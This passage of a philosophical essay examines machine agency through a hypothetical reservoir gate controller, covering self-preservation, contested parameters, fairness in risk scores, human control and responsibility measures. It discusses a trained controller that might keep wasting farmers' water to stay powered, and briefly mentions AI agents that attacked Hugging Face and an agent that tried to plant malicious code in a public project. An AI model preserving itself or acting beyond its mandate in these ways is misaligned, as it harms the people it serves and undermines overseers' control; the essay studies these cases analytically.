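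Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, proposes a test for valuing self-preservation that software could pass. She starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, in a brain or in anything else. On her account, a system values self-preservation if its internal states lead it to pursue courses of action that require its present functional organisation to continue, whether or not it fears death. Valuing self-preservation is one of five capacities that she thinks make up genuine digital agency. The others are starting actions unprompted, psychological continuity over time, responding to reasons, and a stable personality. She regards current reasoning models that preserve themselves and respond to reasons as "emergent agents", and expects later ones to have the remaining capacities.

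Sekatskaya also argues that what is basic for animals need not be basic for machines. Animals had to look for food and avoid predators long before any of them could reason, but language models learned to reason while remaining passive. She concludes that the link between reasoning and starting one's own actions is an accident of evolution. One could argue that the link between agency and staying alive is an accident of evolution too.

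However, Sekatskaya and the enactivists mean different things by self-preservation. The enactivists hold that an organism has goals because it needs to survive, whereas Sekatskaya's machines need to survive because they have long-term goals, which they can't achieve if someone has switched them off. If a program protects itself only to achieve its goal, its self-preservation doesn't show that anything else matters to it, and somebody else may have set that goal.

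### Three gate controllers

Suppose the water leaving the reservoir drives a small turbine, which charges the battery that powers the controller. The original controller does not take this into account, so if its battery is nearly empty and the best-scoring setting is a closed gate, it closes the gate and soon stops working.

In a second version, an engineer adds a penalty of 10 to the score of any setting that would let the battery run out. On a dry afternoon, the shut gate scores 4 and the quarter-open gate scores 9 before any penalty. When the battery is nearly empty, the penalty raises the shut gate's score to 14, so the controller opens the gate a quarter of the way. This keeps the controller running but leaves the farmers worse off.

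For a third version, the engineers train a neural network on a simulated reservoir. They reward it only for keeping flood damage and lost water low over a whole season, not for keeping the battery charged. But whenever the simulated battery runs out, the gate sticks and the losses increase. The network learns to release some water when the battery is low, and it may come to move the gate exactly as the second version does.

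Jaeger would deny agency to all three, since none makes its own parts and all of them work for the council. By Sekatskaya's bare definition, even the original might seem to value self-preservation, because holding water back for the dry season makes sense only if something will be there to release it. But she also requires an agent to keep track of its own continued operation, which the original doesn't do. The second version does, and the third might, depending on what the network represents, but neither has the other four capacities she lists.

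Barandiaran and colleagues would have more trouble with the trained version. In both newer versions, the program moves the gate, water passing through the gate charges the battery, and the battery runs the program, which looks a little like a network of processes that sustain one another. They can dismiss the second version because its battery is handled by a separate subsystem that follows a fixed norm, and they treat such a subsystem as an external constraint on the rest. The trained network has no separate subsystem for the battery. It still differs from a bacterium, because a starved bacterium decays, while a controller with a flat battery stays intact until someone recharges it.

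The engineers could also find out why the trained controller is cautious by training it further with a backup that takes over the gate whenever it stops. This would give it a chance to learn that its own survival no longer affects the score. If it then lets its battery run down, it was protecting itself only as a means to a higher score. If it keeps wasting the farmers' water to stay on, self-preservation has become separate from the goal it was trained for. Even then, the behavior might be a leftover habit, and it would remain unclear whether being switched off was bad for the controller.

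### Where consciousness comes in

Requiring an agent to maintain itself is different from requiring it to be conscious. The view that being switched off is bad for the controller only if it can feel something imposes the second requirement. The table shows what some of the accounts require for agency, or in List's case for free will.

| Account | Self-maintenance | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Required, but not necessarily through metabolism | Not required |
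| Barandiaran and Almendros | Required | Not among the conditions |
| Jaeger | Required, through making its own parts | Not required |
| Sekatskaya | Required as a function | Set aside |
| Dung | Not required | Not required |
| List | Not required | Not required |

Jaeger says that natural agency needs no cognition or intention, and he treats agency as a precondition of consciousness. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly complain that researchers who aim for conscious machines assume there is already an agent to be conscious. Sekatskaya leaves consciousness out because nobody can observe it from outside and philosophers disagree about whether the right functions would be enough for it.

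Self-maintenance alone doesn't obviously give a thing interests. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, yet blowing it out does it no harm. Jaeger replies that organisms, unlike flames, use energy to build the structures that direct their own processes. But people who think a thing must feel to have interests will say that a bacterium has none either, despite this difference. They would also have to say that a program that felt distress whenever the town flooded had something to lose, even if it did nothing to protect its power supply. The original controller doesn't maintain itself, and nothing in its few lines of arithmetic suggests that it feels. If agency requires an interest in the outcome, premise 3 is false of the controller on either view.

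## What people keep when they set the contested elements

The gate controller may not care what happens to the town and the farms, but the people who live there do, so they argue about *w*. A sceptic about premise 2 holds that the program only works out what people have already chosen. If so, people keep the decisive part of everything the controller does, however much latitude they give it.

The things they argue about are contested elements, meaning parts of a system on which affected people disagree and which data alone cannot settle. The controller has several kinds:

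- a weight between goods: *w*, which sets flood damage against lost irrigation water;
- a risk threshold: the maximum water level, which the council could lower to make a dam failure less likely, at the price of storing less water;
- a category in the data: what counts as flood damage, which surely includes repairs to a house but perhaps not a tenant's lost wages;
- permitted actions: whether the program may shut the gate completely, which would leave too little water in the river for the fish;
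- a stopping condition: how long a sensor can fail before the program hands the gate over to an operator.

Data are relevant to all of these. Engineers might find, for example, that the dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year at the current maximum water level and a 1 in 50,000 chance if the level is a metre lower. Two councillors can accept both figures and still disagree about whether the extra safety is worth a metre of water. More measurements could make the figures more precise without resolving that disagreement.

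The program measures both flood damage and lost water in euros, and setting the weight *w* at 0.5 counts every euro equally. At 0.6, a euro of flood damage counts as much as 1.50 euros of lost water, and at 0.7 as much as 2.33 euros. Choosing 0.5 is no more neutral than choosing 0.7, because it rests on two assumptions that people in the town and on the farms disagree about. The first is that losing a thousand euros is as bad for an insured householder as for a farmer close to bankruptcy. The second is that the damage figures include everything important, even the fear of living below a full reservoir.

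The engineers could also work out which *w* best fits how attendants set the gate before there was a program. This would show what the attendants cared about, or what their employer rewarded. A farmer who thought the attendants had always favoured the town would have no reason to accept the result. A survey would have the same problem. If everyone's answer counts equally, the town wins because more people live there, and if answers are weighted by how much land people own, the farms win.

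### One number and two schedules

Suppose the controller plans a whole day at once, and only two schedules are worth considering. Schedule A leads to 2 of flood damage and 8 of lost water, again in thousands of euros. Schedule B leads to 5 of flood damage and 4 of lost water. The formula gives

cost of A = 2*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 6*w*

cost of B = 5*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + *w*

A is cheaper only if *w* is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57. At *w* = 0.5, A costs 5 and B costs 4.5, so the program picks B. At *w* = 0.6, A costs 4.4 and B costs 4.6, so it picks A. By setting *w*, the council determines which schedule the program picks, though it never picks one itself and may never see one.

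A councillor who proposes 0.6 as a compromise between 0.5 and 0.7 may not realise that, on this day, the program picks A at both 0.6 and 0.7, so the people who wanted 0.7 get the same result they would have got with their own number.

On other days the argument about *w* makes no difference. If B led to 7 of lost water instead of 4, the program would choose A at any *w* above 1/4, and nobody on the council has proposed a number that low. The maximum water level can matter more than *w*. A third schedule, C, with 1 of flood damage and 2 of lost water, would beat A and B at every value of *w*. But if C would take the reservoir above the maximum for ten minutes, the program discards it. On that day, whoever set the maximum level would have had more influence than whoever set *w*, even if the council spent all its time debating *w*.

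### Two kinds of fairness in risk scores

A real dispute of this kind concerns scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. By 2017, American courts were using or considering such scores in decisions about bail, parole and sometimes sentencing. In 2016, ProPublica journalists examined COMPAS, a set of scores sold by Northpointe, and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have had a high-risk label. Northpointe replied that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

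Both were right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they could be. Her argument uses four quantities, measured separately for each group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the proportion of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the proportion of those who reoffend who had a low-risk label.
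- FPR, the false positive rate, is the proportion of those who don't reoffend who had a high-risk label.

These are always related by

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups of 1,200 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, and a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both. In the first group, 600 people reoffend, and 390 of them were labelled high-risk. They make up 60 per cent of everyone with that label, so another 260 people had the label but did not reoffend. Since 600 people in this group did not reoffend, the false positive rate is about 43 per cent. In the second group, 480 people reoffend, 312 of whom were labelled high-risk, and another 208 people had the label but did not reoffend. Since 720 people in this group did not reoffend, the false positive rate is only about 29 per cent.

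Equalising the false positive rates requires giving up another equality. Lowering the first group's rate to 29 per cent while keeping the PPV at 0.6 would make the score miss 57 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 35 per cent. Alternatively, the two groups could have the same false positive and false negative rates, but then a high-risk label would mean a 69 per cent chance of reoffending in the first group and 60 per cent in the second. The conflict would disappear if the base rates were equal or the predictions perfect. Neither was true of Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where the recidivism rate was 51 per cent among Black defendants and 39 per cent among white defendants.

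It is mathematically impossible to have every equality, but the mathematics doesn't determine which one people should give up. That depends partly on what the score is for. Suppose courts sentence everyone with a low-risk label to one year and everyone with a high-risk label to three. Among people who would not have reoffended, those in the group with the higher false positive rate would serve about three and a half months longer, on average, than those in the other group. If a high-risk label led to extra help instead, as it does with some scores, a false positive would do much less harm.

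The cutoff between low and high risk is also contested. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as high. Some critics thought 7 was a better cutoff, though the error rates were unequal there too. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a reoffender does from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much harm as wrongly labelling someone else. If it does *k* times as much, the policy that does the least harm on average is to label everyone whose chance of reoffending is above 1/(1 + *k*). This is about 28 per cent at the lower estimate and 6 per cent at the higher one. So two judges can agree that a man has a 20 per cent chance of reoffending but disagree about whether he is high-risk, because they disagree about how bad it is to treat a harmless person as dangerous.

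People can contest even the choice of which outcome a score predicts. *Algorithms and Autonomy* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes a COMPAS scale that estimates the chance that a defendant will either fail to appear in court or be arrested for a new felony before trial. Someone has to decide whether to count a missed hearing and a felony arrest as the same outcome.

### Keeping the mandate

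People who set a contested element can usually change it later. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* calls an agent delegated as long as someone holds a mandate over it. The paper describes a mandate as a record of what the agent may do on someone's behalf, including its goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. Even a thermostat's temperature setting is a minimal mandate in this sense, because the person who sets it gives the device its task and can withdraw that task.

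This doesn't make the thermostat an agent. The theory has a separate test for agency, which requires a system to have standing intentions, perceive its situation, appraise what matters in it, select within constraints, and revise what it does based on results. Anything that has a mandate but fails this test is a "delegated system". The gate controller is one, since it never revises anything based on results. The council's mandate shows who has authority over the controller, but not whether the controller is an agent, since a human employee also works under a mandate and is certainly an agent.

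Authority does not guarantee that a program does what its principal wanted. The theory measures the shortfall as agency loss:

agency loss = value of the best permitted action − value of the action taken

Both values are judged by the mandate. At *w* = 0.6, a program that chose B would cause an agency loss of 4.6 − 4.4 = 0.2. If the council voted for 0.5 but a clerk typed 0.6, the program would choose A. The loss would then be 0.5, because B was better by that amount under the council's vote, even though the program made no mistake with the number it had. In the theory, such failures to translate the mandate are one source of loss, along with poor information and learning in the wrong direction. Breaches of authority are scored separately. A program that chose schedule C would break the limit on the water level, and C's low cost would not count as a gain.

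The paper is purely theoretical. Its measure is easy to apply to the controller because the council's formula puts a number on every schedule. It is harder to apply when a traveller tells an agent "take care of my travel", because an evaluator must first decide what the traveller would have wanted. Agency loss also can't show that the mandate itself is bad, since the loss would be zero if the council set *w* to 1 and the farms dried out.

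An agency loss of zero shows that the council got what it asked for, but not whether the program is an agent or a tool. A program with no agency loss may still add something of its own, just as a solicitor who gets exactly the deal her client would have wanted has still negotiated it.

### Meaningful human control

Someone can have the authority to overrule a program and still have little control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, take up this problem from the debate about weapons that select their own targets. Many people in that debate wanted a human to stay "in the loop", but a person whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop too. Others may have a large effect on what a system does without understanding what it is capable of. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions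 for meaningful control:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person along the chain of design and operation.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski 2025) quotes a later formulation in which the person in the second condition must understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for it.

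Tracking does not require anyone to operate the system directly. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that control depends more on whether the system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals than on how many of its movements they cause. By this standard, a council that sets one number a year could have more control over the reservoir than an attendant who turns the wheel every hour, following instructions on a screen.

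The gate controller tracks some of the council's reasons. If the councillors become more worried about floods, they raise *w*, and on some days the gate opens wider. But if a school camps for a week on the meadow below the dam, the council has an excellent reason not to release water suddenly, and the gate still moves as before because the formula doesn't account for campers. The controller fails the tracking condition for that week unless someone steps in. It fails the tracing condition if nobody on the council or among the engineers understands what a change in *w* does. Kozlovski observes that the framework deliberately leaves open whether it is enough to know how a system typically behaves, or whether one needs expert knowledge of how it works inside.

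Kozlovski also raises a harder problem for both conditions, which is that people's reasons may not favour a single option. After hearing everyone, the councillors might think any *w* from 0.5 to 0.65 reasonable and have no further reason to prefer one of these numbers. That range allows both A and B. But the program needs a single number, so the clerk enters 0.6 because it is round, and the program picks A. The schedule does respond to the number, but the clerk did not choose the number for any reason that favours A over B. The council has ruled out some bad schedules without deciding between the two that are left.

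Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that systems with a high degree of autonomy can and should remain under meaningful human control. Their account isn't a theory of machine agency, and it doesn't deny that machines can be agents. If they are right, showing that people control a program is not enough to show that the program has no share of agency.

### What people want to keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI before how much they would hand over to an AI agent. The survey had 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health. Each person judged one randomly chosen scenario from each area, which gave 2,601 judgements. They rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

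They chose the entire amount in 15 per cent of the judgements and none in 16 per cent. The average was highest for travel, at 2.40, and lowest for mental health and emotional support, at 1.51. People who trusted the AI more wanted to delegate more, and so did those who had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. Those who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate less. Concern about privacy made no clear difference once the researchers had allowed for the other factors.

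Everyone willing to delegate at least a little also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. One wanted it to adjust treatment for a medical condition "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour such "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps the final say. They recommend treating authority separately from how much of the work the AI does.

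The distinction is useful, but the evidence that people want to keep the final say is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Only 8.8 per cent of the 2,156 classifiable answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a human. About 66 per cent asked for help or collaboration, and 48 per cent asked the AI to carry out the task itself. Some people may have taken the final say for granted, since the question was about how the AI should work. One researcher classified all the answers, discussing unclear cases with the others. The sample also leaned towards AI enthusiasts, with 62 per cent of participants holding a positive view of AI. Participants were imagining agents instead of using them.

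The survey measures what people want, which may differ from what they end up keeping. Most of the scenarios also concerned the respondents' own affairs. Someone who lets an agent plan her holiday bears most of the consequences herself, whereas the council sets *w* for people who may have voted against it. Approving a decision and setting its terms are also different ways of keeping authority. A traveller who approves each booking can reject a bad hotel for a reason she hadn't thought of beforehand. The council can reject a schedule this way only if it looks at the schedules, and if it did so every hour, it would hardly need the controller.

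### Whether the decisive part stays with people

The sceptic's claim that people keep the decisive part depends on somebody having set the contested elements, and sometimes nobody has. If the company that built the controller delivered it with *w* at 0.5 and no councillor asked about the number, the program would pick B on the day of the two schedules. The council would have had the authority to change *w* but would have decided nothing. It would be different if the councillors had known about the number and left it alone, because leaving it alone can be a decision.

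Training makes such gaps harder to find. A version of the controller could estimate flood damage with a neural network trained on old insurance claims. Few tenants in the cheapest streets have insurance, so the network would put the cost of flooding there at almost nothing, and the program would let those streets flood first. Nobody would have decided that these tenants should matter less, and the engineers might honestly describe the estimate as a matter of fact, even though it settles one of the town's most contested questions.

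People can sometimes recover an element that nobody set. Suppose a network trained to copy the old attendants has no *w* in its code. It picks B over A, as a program with *w* below 4/7 would. On another day it picks a schedule with 2 of flood damage and 6 of lost water over one with 5 and 4, which requires a *w* above 0.4. If its choices are consistent enough to imply a weight, that weight is between 0.4 and 0.57, and the council can now argue about it. But to keep this part of the decision, the council must first suspect that the network's choices imply a weight, and then run tests like these to find it.

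A program may also recommend the weight. A language-model agent could read the minutes of every public meeting and propose 0.6, and the council could adopt it without much discussion. Formally, the councillors' votes would then have set *w*. List's counterfactuals help to show how much those votes mattered. The councillors' own judgement made a difference if they would have rejected a proposal of 0.5, but if they would have adopted any number the agent proposed, its recommendation determined *w*. If a council deferred to a human adviser in this way, we would say that the adviser had the real influence. Whether we should say the same of the language-model agent depends on whether it is an agent in the philosophical sense, which its influence alone doesn't show.

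People can also do the opposite and pretend to have given away a decision they have kept. Rubel, Castro and Pham call this "agency laundering". In one of their examples, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject. He hands the decision to a committee whose members he knows will abolish it, and tells anyone who complains that the committee decided. A council that favoured the town could likewise order a study from a consultant whose software always recommends a high *w*, then tell the farmers that the computer had chosen the number. Rubel and colleagues hold that it would not be laundering if the chair had appointed the same committee out of a real commitment to democratic decisions. So one can't tell whether a delegation is honest by looking only at the program.

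The people who set an element are often not the people it affects most. Defendants don't choose the cutoff between low and high risk, and farmers with a minority of seats on the council can't set *w*. People in a village further downstream may have no vote at all. The claim that people keep the decisive part can therefore be true of the council but false of nearly everyone who is flooded. This is a serious complaint about how the council uses its power, but it isn't evidence for machine agency, because the councillors hold the part that the farmers lack.

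The unexamined default and the insurance data are different because nobody made the decision in those cases. This doesn't show that the program made it, as a defender of machine agency might conclude. Nobody controls the weather either, and it doesn't follow that the weather decides anything. Showing that people left something unsettled removes one reason for denying that the program had a part, but we would need a further argument to show that it did.

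### Setting the terms and choosing within them

Setting the terms of a choice is different from making it. If a parliament sets a sentence of one to three years for burglary and a judge gives a burglar two, the judge chose the sentence. But if parliament sets a fixed fine for each speed above the limit, and a clerk looks up the fine for a driver caught at 20 kilometres an hour over, parliament has in effect chosen the fine, because the clerk only has to read the table correctly. It would still be parliament's choice if the fine depended on thirty factors and the clerk needed a computer to work it out.

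The gate controller is more like the clerk than the judge. Once the council has set *w* and the maximum level, and the engineers have fixed how to estimate the losses, the forecast determines the schedule, so the program calculates a great deal but settles nothing contested. It matters little that the council could not foresee the schedule. A woman who promises to match whatever her colleagues give to charity has decided how much to give, though she won't know the amount until they have given.

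So the sceptic is largely right about the controller, provided that people set its contested elements. The sceptic's reply is weaker for a language-model agent that the council tells to keep the town safe and treat the farms fairly. On the day of the two schedules, such an agent might pick A and write that people's homes matter more than part of one season's crop. The council gave the agent its mandate and can withdraw it, but didn't specify how much lost water a safer town is worth. Something in the agent's training or its reasoning that day settled this trade-off, which *w* settled for the controller.

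Like the judge, the agent has terms that leave a contested question open. It is harder to establish whether it answers the question as a judge does, since a coin toss could settle it too. To test this, the council could reword the instruction, as with the travel budget, or swap the figures for the farms and the town. If the agent weighed homes against crops the same way each time, that would be some evidence that a stable view about fairness was guiding it. If it didn't, the council would do better to set *w* itself.

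## How agency in one outcome divides between people and programs

When a judge picks a two-year sentence from a range that parliament has set, both the judge and parliament have a part in the sentence. The same idea is applied to programs in Premise 4, which is that an agent has a share of agency in any outcome that depends on what the agent selects.

Suppose that *w* is 0.5 on the day of the two schedules. The program picks B, and the extra water floods a street. The flood depended on the program, because the street would have stayed dry if the program had picked A. It also depended on the council, because the program would have picked A if the council had set *w* to 0.6. Computer scientists have exact ways of measuring how much an outcome depends on each of several factors, so we can first ask whether these measures give the program the right kind of share.

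### Degrees of responsibility

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made the difference, although the votes together obviously did. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore count a vote as a cause if it would have been decisive after some change in the other votes. A factor's degree of responsibility is

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the factor decisive. In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before the result depended on any one of the remaining six, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters is already decisive and scores 1. The five on the losing side score 0, since they did nothing to cause the victory.

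Chockler and Halpern use "responsibility" as a technical term. They deliberately leave out what people intended and what else they could have done, though they accept that moral questions require considering both.

In the flooded street case, the council's choice of *w* and the program's selection of B each score 1. The scores add up to 2, so they can't be portions of a single whole. This may be a point in favour of the measure, since a woman who pays a man to burn down her warehouse doesn't have a smaller part in the fire just because he lit the match.

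However, the measure applies equally to things that aren't agents. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) describes a forest so wet that it burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. The lightning and the arsonist each score 1. In a drier forest, where either would be enough, each would score 1/2.

The scores also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If a model of the reservoir has a variable for the program's selection, that selection scores 1. If the model links *w* and the forecast directly to the gate's position, the program doesn't appear in it. Halpern considers this kind of dependence an advantage, because it makes people argue about which model describes the world better. But a sceptic who thinks the program only works out what the council chose will prefer the model without the extra variable, so the measure can't settle the dispute.

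A companion measure, the degree of blame, accounts for what someone knew beforehand by averaging their degree of responsibility over all the situations they considered possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. Chockler and Halpern imagine ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner, when only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. This measure separates the arsonist from the lightning, because lightning has no expectations. The gate controller does predict flood damage, but that doesn't establish its agency, because the calculation requires only a list of possible situations with their probabilities, and a weather-forecasting program could supply one without affecting the weather.

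### Dividing the flood into fractions

The Shapley value, a method from economics, divides a whole into shares. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), it was originally meant to divide a joint profit fairly among producers. The method adds contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one increases the total. Each contributor's share is the average of that contributor's increases.

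For the flood, suppose *w* starts at 0.6 and the program picks A, so the street is dry. Changing only *w* to 0.5 doesn't flood the street if the program still picks A. Letting only the program's selection change also leaves the street dry, because its formula picks A at 0.6. Whichever change comes second causes the flood and gets all the credit. Averaging over the two possible orders gives the council and the program 1/2 each.

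Contributions can also be unequal. Suppose the street floods only if the main gate and at least one of two farm sluices are open, and all three are open. Of the six possible orders of opening them, the main gate triggers the flood in four and each sluice in one, so the gate's share is 2/3 and each sluice's is 1/6. Their degrees of responsibility would be 1, 1/2 and 1/2. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains that the degree of responsibility allows comparisons between different models, whereas its own Shapley-based value compares contributors within one model.

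Suppose that the reservoir's gate hangs on a rusty hinge. If the hinge had seized up that morning, the gate would have stayed shut and the street dry. The hinge's turning therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as the council's choice and the program's selection. Its Shapley value is 1/3, and the council's falls from 1/2 to 1/3 even though the council acted no differently. Adding the rain would reduce each value to 1/4. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that only a factor that contributes nothing is guaranteed a value of zero. The colour of the gate therefore scores zero, but the hinge does not, because it contributes to the outcome.

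A causal share in an outcome is therefore not enough for a share of agency in it. This doesn't refute premise 4, which applies only to agents, because a hinge selects nothing and so isn't an agent. But premise 4 also assigns a share of agency to some agents who have none. The anaesthetist who woke her patient is an agent, and his sale of the house depended on her choice, but she had no part in the sale as an agent.

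One could repair the premise by requiring that the outcome be one of those the agent was choosing between. This leaves out things agents do unknowingly, such as alerting the prowler in Davidson's example, but it correctly excludes the anaesthetist, who wasn't choosing whether the house would be sold. The gate controller meets the new requirement because it compared flood damage of 5 under B with 2 under A. Philosophers and sociologists disagree about what such a comparison adds to what people have done.

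### A child raking leaves

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, grades agents by what they can do. A robot that moves around a room putting objects of a certain shape into a bucket has basic agency, because it pursues a goal on the basis of representations. More advanced agents follow rules while pursuing goals, as footballers do, and some also act under an authority that can stop them or take over. Responsible agents can understand criticism of their actions and respond by defending or changing their behavior. Nyholm concludes that an automated car, but only in traffic, has all of these kinds of agency except the responsible kind.

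The gate controller does about as well at its reservoir. It uses a forecast to try to keep losses low, it never breaks the maximum-level rule, and the council can switch it off.

Nyholm then asks who started the activity and for whose purposes. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting individually. If her father tells her to rake the leaves and makes sure she does it properly, they are acting together, even if she does most of the work. Nyholm thinks the car resembles the child with the rake, because the passenger decides to go to the grocery store and can intervene on the way. A car can also have two human partners, when its owner sets the destination and the manufacturer, who monitors and updates the software, determines how the car drives there.

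On this view, the council and the program flooded the street together. The program did most of the work, and the council started and supervises the collaboration. The comparison with the child supports this well, since nobody would deny that she is raking just because the idea was her father's.

But the child can also do things that the car can't. Nyholm himself lists small children as capable of independent agency and automated cars as incapable of it. Unlike the controller, which has no other activity to return to, the girl could drop the rake and go back to her toys. This may be part of why we regard the raking as something she does.

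Nyholm limits his account to systems that people can stop or update, and accepts that a machine out of control would need a different account. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are hard to classify in these terms. OpenAI had the power to stop them, so they acted under an authority. But it would be absurd to say that OpenAI collaborated with its agents on an attack it neither wanted nor knew about at the time.

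### A working dog

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that current AI systems have supervised agency but denies that people collaborate with them. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side aren't going for a walk together. What they lack, most philosophers agree, is a shared intention, and Köhler considers three accounts of what that is:

- For Margaret Gilbert, the partners commit themselves in a way that obliges each to do their part. Only something that can have obligations could do this.
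- For John Searle, each partner has an intention of the form "we intend", which is a basic biological phenomenon that nobody can break down into simpler ones.
- For Michael Bratman, each partner intends that they do the thing together, and that they do it because of both intentions and through plans that fit together. Both of them also know all this.

Gilbert's and Searle's accounts exclude current machines. Bratman's is easier for a machine to satisfy, but Köhler argues that an automated car doesn't need to satisfy it. The car may intend to drive to a certain address while the passenger intends to use the car to get home. Neither has to intend that *they* drive home together, and the car can do its job without that intention. Giving one partner authority over the other doesn't change this, because on the extended version of Bratman's account that Köhler considers, a subordinate must still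 share the intention.

The gate controller can't intend that it and the council run the reservoir together, because nothing in its code represents the council.

Köhler prefers to compare an AI system to a working dog. A dog that finds drugs for the police is both an agent and an instrument. In another of Nyholm's examples, an adult takes a child along to rob a bank, and the child holds the gun and does most of the work. Köhler suggests that the adult is likewise using the child as an instrument. On this view, the program at the reservoir contributes a simple kind of agency, which the council uses.

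Köhler's argument against collaboration is convincing for the car and the controller, because a shared intention wouldn't explain anything they do. It is less clear that calling a program an instrument reduces its part in what happens. When police use a dog to find heroin in a suitcase, the dog still does the finding. Köhler is mainly concerned with who is morally responsible for harm, and he thinks it makes no difference to that whether someone exposes a bystander to a five per cent risk by using a dog or a machine that isn't an agent. He may well be right, but the cases still differ in agency, because a dog that bit the bystander would be acting and a machine that injured him would not.

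A defender of premise 4 could therefore accept everything Köhler says. His account mainly undermines the common inference that a program can't be an agent because people use it as a tool.

Köhler leaves open whether a machine could satisfy Bratman's conditions, and some language-model agents may now come close. A coding assistant can propose a plan, change it when the programmer objects, and keep track of which parts she will write herself. If those plans guide what it does, it has something that functions like an intention that she and it finish the program together. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also exchanged plans, and some gave up their own remaining chances so that they could run an experiment for the others. If their messages reflected what guided their actions, they were closer to acting together with one another than with anyone at OpenAI.

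### A longer arm

Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, agrees that an AI system always gets its purposes from people, but rejects the view that it is just a tool. He argues that a neural network isn't separate from people in the way a tool is separate from its user, because its data consist largely of what people have written and done, and people train it until its output serves their purposes. He starts from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's theory that thinking can extend beyond the brain into a person's surroundings, and applies it to action.

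Köhler finds two kinds of agent at the reservoir, the people and the program they use, whereas Noller holds that only people act and that the program extends what they can do. Noller distinguishes his view from theories in which humans and machines share responsibility.

Suppose a grandmother writes to her grandson in Polish and a program translates her letter into English, which she can't read. The letter is still from her, and it would be strange to call the program its second author. But the program does more than a pen does, and it can do so only because many people have written in both languages.

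The idea that programs extend human agency works less well when the people involved want different things. Suppose the controller learned to estimate lost harvests from the farmers' own records. The farmers would have helped to make the program, but when it let their fields go dry, it would extend the council's agency against theirs. Another difficult case is the AI agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI had set the agent's task but did not want it to do this, so it is hard to see whose purposes the agent extended. Noller allows that improper use of AI can restrict human agency instead of extending it, but this describes how such an incident affects people, not who or what was acting.

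### Agency in the arrangement

Relational accounts deny that agency belongs to the program or the council separately. The French sociologist Bruno Latour gave a well-known version when he wrote about automatic door closers. People who install one delegate to it the work of a porter, who would otherwise shut the door behind every visitor. For Latour, anything that makes a difference to what happens is an actor. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) quotes a list of his that includes a hammer, a cat, a rug and a mug.

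In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) develop a more recent version with a child psychiatry example they constructed from current research. During the pandemic, a boy named Noah learns to wash his hands carefully, and over the years this becomes a compulsion. His therapists see him for 45 minutes a week. Between sessions he wears a wristband that measures his skin conductance and heart rate and alerts him when his stress rises, so that he can resist the urge to wash.

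Noah's washing has become automatic, and the wristband may learn to adjust its own warning thresholds, so agency doesn't divide neatly into Noah's purposes and the wristband's automatic behaviour. Kropp and Renner conclude that agency arises between Noah, the wristband and the therapists, and they call it "co-agency". By the same reasoning, the council, formula, forecast and gate together flooded the street. The program contributes by turning a political decision about *w* into a specific volume of water.

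This account explains why the Shapley fractions seem artificial. The council couldn't set a gate every hour without the program, and the program would have no *w* without the council, so it makes little sense to ask which half of the flood each produced.

Kropp and Renner use Latour's distinction between intermediaries, whose output one can work out from their input, and mediators, which change what passes through them. They hold that algorithms are nearly always mediators. But anyone who knows *w*, the forecast and the formula can work out exactly what the controller will do, so by the letter of this definition it is an intermediary. A rusty hinge is a mediator by the same definition, because no one can predict which mornings it will stick.

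Kropp and Renner can distinguish a person from a hinge. They say that people can deliberately change technology, whereas technology can't change itself, and that the actors who authorise the use of an AI system never include the system. The first claim needs some qualification, since a wristband that adjusts its own thresholds changes itself a little. A more serious problem is that both claims are about what particular members of the arrangement can do. Kropp and Renner could reply that these abilities also depend on the arrangement, as a councillor's authority depends on an election. They do, but they also depend on the member, since an election could not give a hinge the ability to authorise anything.

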